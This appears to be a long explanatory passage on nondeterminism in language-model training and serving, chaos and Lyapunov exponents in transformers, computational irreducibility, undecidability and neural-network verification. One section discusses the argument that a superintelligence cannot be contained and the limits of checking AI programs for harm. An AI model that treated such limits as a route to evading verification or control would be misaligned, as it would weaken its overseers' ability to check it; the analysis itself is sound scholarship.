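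A model's political leanings can also differ between training runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how much models agreed with Democratic positions after several kinds of further training. The typical standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. One reason is that some of these methods train a model on its own answers, so a new seed leads to different answers and different rewards.

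### When the two halves of reinforcement learning disagree

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, a fast server generates the answers, and a separate training program recalculates the probability of each token before adjusting the weights.

The server generates one token at a time, while the training program processes the whole answer at once, so the two can round differently. When Xin and colleagues compared an ordinary server and training program over 100 steps, the share of tokens with identical probabilities ranged from 1.0% to 47.7%.

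The basic method assumes that the model in the training program also generated the answers. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 on the server and 0.12 in the training program. In 1,000 answers it appears about 100 times instead of 120, so it has too little influence. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the token's contribution by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2.

Thinking Machines compared three runs in which a Qwen model with about eight billion weights learned to solve mathematics problems. In the run without importance weighting, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the difference between the two programs' probabilities jumped. With importance weighting to correct for the difference, training went smoothly, although small differences remained. In the third run, the researchers made the two programs agree to the last bit, and training was smooth without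 any correction.

Xin and colleagues got a similar result with Detent, using a smaller model and a training recipe already known to collapse in BF16. With the standard programs, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the two programs' results matched exactly through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. Detent took 18% more time per token.

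These experiments show that rounding differences can ruin a run, but not how often they do. Importance weighting also worked for Thinking Machines, so exact agreement isn't the only remedy. Exact agreement doesn't make the whole run repeatable, because the backward pass can still add numbers in a different order each time.

### Repeatable training at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the backward pass too. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that are deterministic and batch-invariant in both training and serving. Three parts of the backward pass needed special treatment:

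- In attention, cores used to add their numbers to shared totals in whatever order they finished. Each core now keeps its own totals, and the program adds these together in a fixed order.
- In the mixture-of-experts layers, several chips could write to the same area of memory on another chip, and their timing affected where each number went. The program now settles the order of the tokens beforehand and keeps the senders' data apart.
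- One matrix multiplication has only 24 outputs, so small batches require splitting its sums among several cores. The program stores the partial sums separately and then adds them in a fixed order.

According to DeepSeek, all this reduces speed very little. The main benefit is easier debugging. If the loss suddenly jumps, developers can return to a saved copy of the weights, repeat the same steps and look for the calculation that caused it. Without determinism, the jump might not happen again. Repeatable arithmetic also helps them find faulty hardware, because a chip that gives a different result for the same calculation must have a fault.

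DeepSeek's training also includes deliberate randomness. The program rounds certain gradients to BF16 to halve some of the traffic between chips, and it rounds them up or down at random. A number three tenths of the way from one BF16 value to the next has a 30% chance of rounding up. A rerun can match the original run only if it uses the same random numbers. Debugging requires repeating only a short stretch of training, but proving that a whole run is repeatable would mean paying for a second full run and comparing the weights.

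### What a recipe fixes

Repeating a training recipe with different random seeds gives networks with fairly similar average performance on familiar kinds of tests, which is one reason developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller ones. The networks can still answer many individual questions differently, and sometimes they differ in how often they follow an instruction. Using the same seeds changes little unless the software routines, the chips and the number of machines also stay the same.

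One trained network's test results therefore depend only partly on its training recipe. If a developer retrains a model, even on the same data, the earlier results for particular prompts may no longer apply. To show that a new recipe is better, a developer needs several training runs of both the new recipe and the old one.

Someone who only wants the same network can copy the file of weights exactly, with almost no effort. Repeating the training bit for bit is useful for questions about the training itself, such as whether a published model came from the data its developer names. An outsider could check this by rerunning a deterministic recipe, but would need the data, the seeds, the software and the same number and type of chips.

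## Measuring whether small differences grow

A rounding error in the last digit is harmless if it shrinks, but it can change a whole answer if it grows. Chaos is a property of a process that repeats some step, and a language model involves three such processes. Calling the model chaotic, as people often do when tiny errors change its answers, is therefore ambiguous. Farid distinguishes the processes by the step they repeat: one layer in a forward pass, one weight update in training, and one token in generation. A difference can grow in one of them and shrink in another. In training, as described earlier, changing one bit of one weight leads to a different network, but researchers did not find the exponential growth that defines chaos. That leaves the forward pass and generation to examine.

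### Putting a number on growth

Researchers who work with real systems use a finite-time version of the Lyapunov exponent. If a very small difference d₀ has become d after K steps, the exponent is

λ = (1/K) × ln(d / d₀)

Suppose three steps multiply the difference by 4, 0.5 and 2. Together they multiply it by 4, so λ is ln 4 divided by 3, or 0.46 per step. When a system has many variables, the largest exponent refers to the combination of changes that grows most.

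The exponent λ also determines how long a difference takes to become large. A difference δ reaches order one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are around 10⁻¹⁶. Since ln(10¹⁶) is about 36.8, such an error takes about 37/λ steps, or about 368 steps if λ is 0.1. Making the error a thousand times smaller would then add only about 69 steps.

The usual way to measure λ is to run two copies of the system that start a tiny distance apart. After each step, the program records how much the distance has grown, then moves the second copy back to its original distance from the first to keep the two close.

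Jones (2026) points out in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that rounding can spoil this measurement. Suppose rounding shifts every result by about 10⁻⁷ and the two copies start 10⁻¹⁰ apart. After one step they are about 10⁻⁷ apart, which looks like thousandfold growth and an exponent of about 7, even if the system shrinks differences. Repeating the measurement with a different starting distance can reveal this error, because a true exponent stays the same while a false one rises by 2.3 each time the starting distance is made ten times smaller. Jones found falsely positive exponents in early runs of a model with 70 billion weights and traced them to one calculation done in lower precision.

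### Through the layers

The first theory of chaos in deep networks was about untrained networks with random weights. As Farid recounts, Poole and colleagues showed in 2016 that in very wide random networks, small weights make two similar inputs more alike from layer to layer (order), while large weights move them apart (chaos). The boundary depends on χ, the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared difference between two nearly equal inputs. Over fifty layers, the squared difference shrinks to 0.5% of its original size if χ = 0.9 and grows 117-fold if χ = 1.1.

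Schoenholz and colleagues then showed that information about the input survives many layers only near χ = 1, so very deep networks can be trained only if their starting weights lie near that boundary. Researchers later trained networks with 10,000 layers by choosing the starting weights even more carefully. But this theory describes networks before training changes their weights.

A forward pass through a trained language model is too short to be chaotic in the strict sense, because chaos concerns long-run behavior and the pass ends after at most about 100 steps. Each layer also has its own weights, so the model doesn't repeat the same step. A finite-time exponent is still a useful measure of how much the layers stretch small differences.

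Farid measured it for two small Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved during training. The exponent for the whole network rose from 0.87 per layer before training to about 1.1 in the 6-layer model, and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the 12-layer model. The trained networks can therefore multiply a small change by about e^6.6, or 700, in the 6-layer model and by about 1,000 in the 12-layer model. Part of this growth occurs because all the numbers in these networks tend to get larger from layer to layer, rather than because of extra sensitivity.

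Individual layers became much more sensitive during training than the network as a whole. Different layers are most sensitive to different changes in their input, so the stretching partly cancels. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 4 and the second by 1/4, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer alone has an exponent of ln 4, or 1.39, but the two together leave both numbers unchanged, so their combined exponent is 0.

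Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed small changes through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and repeated the analysis on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Attention and the feed-forward networks stretched differences, while normalisation counteracted the stretching. Doubling the initial change doubled the difference in the middle layers, which is expected of any smooth function, chaotic or not.

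### Changes as small as a rounding error

The picture looks much wilder for changes close to the size of a rounding error. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. They used Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and distinguished three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
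- In the chaotic regime, the change survives and sets off different rounding errors in the layers, and these errors determine most of what happens to the output.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors.

With the prompt "The capital of France is" and 32-bit arithmetic, the constant regime ended at changes of about 10⁻¹⁰, whichever combination of numbers the researchers altered. Other number formats moved the boundaries but produced the same pattern.

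The researchers also changed prompts in a long series of tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. For 100 general-knowledge questions on Llama, the median ratio was 0 and the mean was 8.84 million. Most steps left the output unchanged, and a few made it jump. The jumps were small, since the maximum drift over a whole series was 0.015, but dividing a small jump by a tiny step gives a huge ratio.

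Harmless rounding can produce a similar pattern. Suppose we increase a number in steps of 0.00001 and round each result to two decimals. The rounded number stays the same for 999 steps out of 1,000 and then jumps by 0.01, which is 1,000 times the step. The median ratio of jump to step is 0, but the mean is 1, which is correct. Llama's mean was in the millions, although the network's largest true stretch for the France prompt was only about 615. Most of the jumps therefore probably cancel out, because each tiny change produces a different mix of rounding errors.

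An experiment with averaging supports this reading. A single measurement of that largest stretch gave more than 900, but the average over 100 slightly shifted inputs was close to 600. The function underneath the rounding noise is smooth and has moderate slopes. Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, but they did not compute a Lyapunov exponent, and the apparent sensitivity depended on the size of the change, which is a sign of rounding by Jones's test.

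Rounding noise can still determine which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a point and tested a grid of changes around it, each at most 10⁻⁸, with neighbouring points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs, compared with the 50% expected if it were chosen by coin toss at each point. They chose the point for its fragility, so the 16% doesn't measure how often answers change in normal use. They also suspect that rounding explains many failures in teams of AI agents, but they did not test this.

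### From token to token

In ordinary generation, choosing a token removes small differences. The logits in the earlier toy network were 3.0 and 1.5. If rounding changes the first to 2.9999, greedy decoding still picks "1", so the next input is unchanged. In a real model, the stored results for earlier tokens would still differ slightly, even though the text is the same.

Jaca and colleagues observed this in the DeepSeek model. They slightly changed the numbers representing a prompt, generated text with greedy decoding and compared the result with the unchanged run. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance grew quickly before levelling off. The finite-time exponent was negative before the first different token and positive after it.

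An exponential curve generally fit this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues report the number of tokens before the first difference instead of an overall Lyapunov exponent for the model. They interpret their results, including irregular patterns in how often the model returns to similar states, as evidence that language models operate near the edge of chaos.

They also limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never differed, and with very small windows they differed almost at once. With medium windows, the changed prompt left the window before it had altered any token, so the runs never differed. With large windows they did differ, but later than with very small ones. This is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward, but not that the difference grows exponentially.

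Near ties could explain the delay without any growth. Suppose a disturbance of 0.01 in the logits swaps one token in 200 on average. A disturbance of 0.001 would then swap about one in 2,000, because gaps that small are ten times rarer, and the wait for a swap would be ten times as long. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1, the same reduction would add only 23 steps to the wait. Jaca and colleagues used disturbances between 0.00025 and 0.0005, too narrow a range to tell these two patterns apart.

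Yuan and colleagues' experiments with different number formats cover a much wider range. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If differences grew with an exponent of 0.1 per token, these smaller errors would delay the first difference between answers by only about 110 tokens, and nearly all long answers would still differ. But on the 500 mathematics problems, almost all answers differed in BF16 and only 2.2% did in FP32. This fits near ties much better than growth at that rate. It doesn't rule out very slow growth, since an exponent of 0.001 would mean a delay of about 11,000 tokens.

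Greedy decoding can even settle into a repeating cycle, the opposite of chaos. Farid had GPT-2 and the larger of the two Pythia models continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each. With each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended up repeating the same passage, typically about 22 tokens long. The longer GPT-2 repeated itself, the larger the change in its logits needed to break the repetition. The smallest gap between the top two logits was typically 0.36 in the second repetition and 3.63 by the twentieth. These are small, early models, and a modern one may write for much longer without repeating itself. But a process that settles into a cycle isn't chaotic, even if a rounding error early in the text can affect which cycle it reaches.

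### Feeding back an average

The strongest evidence of chaos comes from a different way of running a language model. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Instead of feeding back the embedding of one chosen token, Jones fed back the average of all tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose token "1" has the embedding (1, 0) and probability 0.818, and token "2" has the embedding (0, 1) and probability 0.182. The next input is then (0.818, 0.182). If rounding changes the first probability to 0.817, the next input becomes (0.817, 0.183). Ordinary greedy decoding would feed back (1, 0) in both cases.

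Such averages have a practical use in a method called Soft Thinking, which lets models reason without committing to one word at a time. To make the method easier to analyse, Jones kept the prompt fixed and had each average replace the previous one instead of being added to a growing text. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, the changing state is therefore a single list of 896 numbers, and every step applies the same smooth function to it.

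Jones varied the temperature and a setting called steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state in one layer. In the main experiments, this list was the average difference between the model's internal states for philosophical and everyday sentences. With some settings, the process settles into a loop, in which the most probable tokens might repeat "is it" forever, or a blank line followed by "The existence". With others, it never seems to repeat, and the text might alternate irregularly between "The question" and "The existence".

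Jones counted a process as chaotic if its largest exponent was above 0.001 and it did not repeat within 32 steps. On a grid of 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering, 30% met both criteria. Jones followed 192 of these for 100,000 steps, and 143 did not settle into a loop in that time. Some of the other 49 took tens of thousands of steps to settle, so a process can look chaotic for a long time and still end up repeating.

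Random lists of numbers had a similar effect, so the chaos didn't depend on the philosophical sentences. Without steering, changing the temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models that were not mixtures of experts. With steering, Jones also found chaos in models with 70 and 72 billion weights.

### Why chaos appears at middling temperatures

The chain rule shows where the growth comes from. One step multiplies a small difference by the slope of the network and then by the slope of the averaging. The slope of the averaging depends on the temperature T. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings 1 and −1 and logits 0.5 and −0.5. If the first token has probability p, the average embedding is 2p − 1, and its slope is 4p(1 − p)/T.

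| Temperature | Probability of the first token | Slope of the averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.002 |

At a high temperature, the probabilities hardly respond to the logits. At a low one, the most likely token has nearly all the probability, and a small change in the logits can't alter that. The averaging passes on differences most strongly at temperatures in between, where several tokens have substantial probability. In four long series of runs without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. This argument doesn't exclude chaos at low temperatures, because the probabilities can still change sharply with the logits when the top tokens are almost exactly tied.

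Competition between tokens isn't enough to cause chaos, however. Jones proved this for models that use the same embeddings for input and output, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the transformer were removed and the average went straight back into the same averaging step, a quantity like energy would fall at every step, so the process could neither cycle nor be chaotic.

Chaos also sets in through a known pattern. As Jones changed the steering at a fixed temperature, a loop of 3 steps turned into one of 6, then 12, 24 and so on. Each doubling needed a smaller change than the one before, and the ratio between successive changes approached 4.669, the same constant as in the doublings of the logistic map. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688. Measurement error is unlikely to produce this number by chance, so the agreement strongly supports the claim that the chaos is real.

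### The same rounding error in two regimes

Jones then tested how a rounding difference affects chaotic and repeating processes, using 192 of each on Qwen2.5-0.5B in 64-bit arithmetic. Jones ran each process twice from the same start for 1,500 steps, changing only the batch layout. Towards the end, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic processes but only 7 of the repeating ones.

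In the chaotic processes, the differences also reached 1% of the size of the state at about the step the exponent predicts, with a median ratio of 0.91. In three larger models, the states moved apart in all 68 chaotic processes and in 1 of the 68 repeating ones. When Jones kept the batch layout the same in both runs, every process on the small model matched to the last bit, including the chaotic ones.

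The contrast depends on very precise arithmetic. In BF16, the two runs differed within a step or two in almost every case, even for repeating processes, because the rounding errors are so large that they don't have to grow before the runs differ.

The text isn't a reliable guide to the regime either. On one line of settings, with a different kind of steering, Jones found 182 chaotic processes, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly over all 2,000 steps. In one of these, the text looked periodic because it cycled through the same seven tokens, but the probability of the last token varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

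### Loops with a proof

Jones proved that the process returns exactly to its starting point in three of the repeating loops. An ordinary calculation can't show this, because rounding might hide a small difference. Jones therefore used interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. For example, if x lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and y between 2.9 and 3.1, then xy must lie between 5.51 and 6.51. The computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true value always stays between them.

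Applying this method to all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B proves that, at one setting, the process has a loop of exactly 8 steps that draws in states close enough to it. At another setting, it has two such loops, one of 2 steps and one of 3, so the same model with the same settings can end in different loops depending on where it starts. The proof covers only states extremely close to each loop, and it doesn't show which of the two loops the process reaches from its usual starting point.

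These proofs concern repetition. The evidence for chaos is numerical, although it is extensive and another program, written separately, confirmed it in two cases.

### What can be called chaotic

Jones warns that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system from the one with the fixed prompt and the averaged token. Farid states that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation, but also lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. These statements can both be true because Jaca and colleagues measured divergence in ordinary generation without obtaining an overall exponent, and Jones measured exponents for a different system.

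Strictly speaking, only the mathematical function with exact numbers can be chaotic, because a deterministic program with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, as a pseudo-random generator does. Jones's process has 896 numbers of 64 bits each, which allows 2^57,344 states, a number with more than 17,000 digits. The limit hardly matters in practice, because the program can look chaotic for longer than anyone will run it.

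The limit can be much lower when the model feeds back real tokens. If the model in Jones's setup always fed back its top token, there would be only 151,936 possible inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the process would have to repeat within that many steps. In ordinary generation the text keeps growing, so, as Farid notes, the model never returns to an earlier state. But every model has a maximum length. If the program drops the oldest tokens at that point, the number of possible texts is finite again, and a repeat must come eventually. With the same vocabulary and the 3,096-token limit that Jaca and colleagues used, the number of possible texts has about 16,000 digits, so the repeat may not come within any useful time.

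The averaged-token process can fairly be called chaotic at certain settings, with the qualification about finite computers. A forward pass can be very sensitive, but it is too short to be chaotic. Ordinary generation is sensitive where tokens nearly tie, but when a token is swapped, the difference jumps rather than growing smoothly and exponentially. Ordinary generation may have a positive exponent under some suitable definition, but the current evidence doesn't show one.

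Chaos also wouldn't make a model random. Jones's chaotic processes gave exactly the same results, bit for bit, when the batch layout stayed the same, so the differences came from changes in the layout and the processes only enlarged them.

A system can be sensitive to small differences in one part and still be stable in other ways. Jones gave school mathematics problems to three reasoning models in two batch layouts, using both Soft Thinking and ordinary sampled reasoning. The layout changed 10% to 29% of the answers, depending on the model and method. But nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached its step limit in at least one layout. When it finished in both, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary reasoning. These low figures may not hold for longer reasoning, because one of the models still gave different answers to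 9% and 17% of problems in a later test with a higher step limit.

Chaos in the averaged-token process was also a poor guide to a model's ordinary work. Across 4,000 multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts where that process was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for how hard each multiplication was.

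## Deciding what can be predicted without running the system

Imprecise measurements limit forecasts of chaotic systems, but they aren't a problem for people who run a language model. On a repeatable server, they can find out what the model will do with a prompt by running a copy first. It is much harder to predict what the model will do without running it, or with prompts nobody has thought of yet.

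"Too complex to predict" can mean that no method gets the result faster than running the system, that no general method can answer the question, or that a method exists but would take too long. These obstacles have different consequences and workarounds.

### No quicker way than running it

Some processes have a shortcut that gives a later state without computing every step in between. The toy generator described earlier returns to its starting number every 16 steps. A million is 62,500 times 16, so if it starts at 7, it will be back at 7 after a million steps. Even the chaotic logistic map has a shortcut. Each step doubles the angle θ, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ).

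The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, contrasts such processes with the orbit of an idealised planet, which a formula gives directly. The saving must be large to count, because we can always write a rule that does several steps at once. Such a rule is more complicated and may save no work, according to Wolfram Science.

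A standard example is rule 110, which works on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Irreducibility is hard to prove because it is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Wolfram Science notes that we normally can't tell whether our method is the most efficient one, and that new algorithms have sometimes suddenly made computations much faster. Irreducibility is also hard to define. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, calls a process irreducible if the shortest program that turns the input into the output is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process itself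 is a program that turns the input into the output, and its length stays the same however many steps it runs, so no sufficiently long computation can meet this definition.

Irreducibility also limits how many steps a predictor can skip, but not how fast it can run them. Wolfram Science argues that a predictor has to run faster than the system it predicts. A copy of a language model on a faster chip does this even if it has to perform every step, and weather models finish well before the weather they predict.

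In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define an "innocent form of emergence". A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's starting state and rules, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. Such a property adds nothing to the parts and their rules. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Bedau meant this as a claim about the system itself, while critics such as Wilson object that it describes only the limits of our knowledge. Both can be right about different cases. Bedau's view fits systems for which no derivation shorter than simulation exists, while the critics' view fits a language model's new skill if we call it emergent because nobody has found a derivation yet.

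### Predicting less detail

A system with no shortcut to its exact result may still have a shortcut to a rougher one. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* by grouping the cells of such automata into blocks and looking for a simpler rule that the blocks follow.

Rule 146 is an example. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. We can predict part of the jumbled-looking pattern by dividing the row into blocks of three and calling a block full when all its cells are 1. Three steps later, a block is full only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. Any run of three or more 1s loses one cell at each end per step, and no new run of that length forms. So we can tell, without working out any other cell, that a run of 101 will have shrunk to three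 after 49 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for automata in all of Wolfram's classes. *Prediction* (2010) notes that even rule 110 becomes relatively simple when described this way, and compares it to the air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of any one of the air's roughly 10²⁵ molecules beyond a few collisions, but physicists can predict its pressure very well.

These results count against the conclusion on Wolfram Science that almost no behaviour that seems complex to us can have an easy theory. Whether an easy theory exists depends on what we want to know. The rough description of rule 146 is useless to someone who needs the value of cell 37, and someone who asks whether a language model will ever reveal a particular password also needs an exact answer.

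### Questions no general method can answer

Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". If we give D its own text, H's result must be wrong, so H can't exist.

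Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others don't. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that undecidability can also arise in mechanics. A particle bouncing between suitably shaped mirrors can simulate any computer program, so whether the particle will ever reach a certain region can be undecidable, even if we know its starting position exactly. This differs from chaos, where knowing the starting position more exactly lets us predict further ahead.

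*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine whether a program will harm people. For any program T that runs in isolation and harms nobody, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

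The proof is correct, but it rules out only a method that works for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. An engineer can also use a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is harmless. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, although it must reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this kind of checker by definition, because they require a control method to block harmful programs and allow all others.

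They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but reply that a superintelligence would be too general for this because it would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This reply is somewhat convincing for an agent that runs whatever code it finds on the internet. But builders don't have to let a system run every program it is able to run. The argument also depends on the system having at least one harmful action available, which builders can sometimes prevent.

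Alfonseca and colleagues give another example of a problem that no method can solve in general, but that can be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder from 1989 is the five-state busy beaver.

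### Limited inputs and unlimited memory

Undecidability requires an unlimited supply of cases or steps. The toy network described earlier has only four possible inputs, so we can check them all:

| Last two tokens | Score for "1" | Score for "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Token "1" has the higher score for every input, so with greedy decoding this network will never output "2". In principle, the same method works for any language model with a maximum input length, because the number of possible inputs is finite.

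An agent that can store notes outside the model can be harder to predict. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Schuurmans then checked the model's output for every case that could come up. If the memory is unlimited, it is undecidable whether this system will ever stop, even though Schuurmans knew in advance what the model would do at each step. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports a similar result for a model without external memory, provided that it can write text of unlimited length.

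What can be predicted also depends on the precision of the numbers a network computes with. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in a version that only accepts or rejects a text. Whether such a network accepts at least one text is undecidable if texts can have any length and the numbers aren't limited to a fixed format. Limiting either one makes the question decidable, though answering it may still take far too much computation.

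Real computers have limited memory and precision, so strictly speaking, questions about them are always decidable. This doesn't help in practice if the memory has more possible states than anyone could ever go through.

### What a complete check costs

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. A computer checking a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

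A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In the toy network, the score for "1" minus the score for "2" equals twice the output of the first hidden unit plus the output of the second. Neither output can be negative, and the second is positive whenever both inputs are. So "1" scores higher than "2" for every pair of positive inputs.

Larger networks are harder to analyze because each unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero when its sum is negative. If we knew which units output zero, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic. But with 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of zero and nonzero outputs to consider.

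Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* how to avoid checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, since many units don't affect the answer to a given question. They tested the method on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, developed as a prototype for warning drones of possible collisions. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a proof, or certificate, applies to every combination of distances, speeds and directions in the region it covers, including those no test flight would produce.

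Katz and colleagues also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution. Here the solution is an input that makes the network misbehave, and one forward pass confirms it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that any of them has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A fault can therefore be easy to demonstrate once someone finds an input that triggers it, but there may be no short proof that a sound network has no faults.

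Narrower networks don't help. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. They also studied networks that run repeatedly on their own output, as when a controller steers a vehicle step by step. The difficulty of finding out whether the network can reach a certain state depends on the number of steps:

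| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a tally, so 1,000 steps take 1,000 marks | NP-complete |
| Written as an ordinary number | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The problem in the second row is much harder because a step count of a trillion takes only 13 digits to write. NEXP-complete problems provably can't be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the input.

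The proof stores a computer's whole memory in one number. Bournez and colleagues write that number in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 in memory and the digit 3 for each 1. The memory 0 1 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64, or 31/64. This encoding requires exact arithmetic. A BF16 number has eight binary digits, enough for only about four memory cells, so the undecidable case does not arise on an actual chip.

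Engineers have built good tools for analyzing simple networks like those in the collision system, but such tools still mostly don't work on transformers, according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). The paper proves that, for one simplified kind of transformer, checking whether two of them accept exactly the same texts can take memory that grows exponentially with their size.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

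NP-completeness alone doesn't show that a problem takes exponential time, so computer scientists often also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero.

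In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exponent in the new running time is about n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. The refutation removes one reason for saying that verifying networks must take exponential time. It does not affect NP-completeness, and it is consistent with an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out exponents such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the earlier results still hold under this hypothesis in slightly weaker form.

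The new algorithms don't make any real network easier to check. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT problems at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, a number with more than two billion digits. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that there would be no immediate consequences for almost everyone (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

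The speed-up also doesn't carry over to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected network of points. The natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n × log n variables for n points, and the extra variables cancel the speed-up. Translating a neural network's arithmetic also takes many variables per unit, so the speed-up may be lost there too.

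### Averages and trends

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Forecasts of language models are similar. When Xin and colleagues changed the load on a server, the text changed on most of their mathematics problems but the final answer changed on only a few, so the share of correct answers was far easier to predict than the wording.

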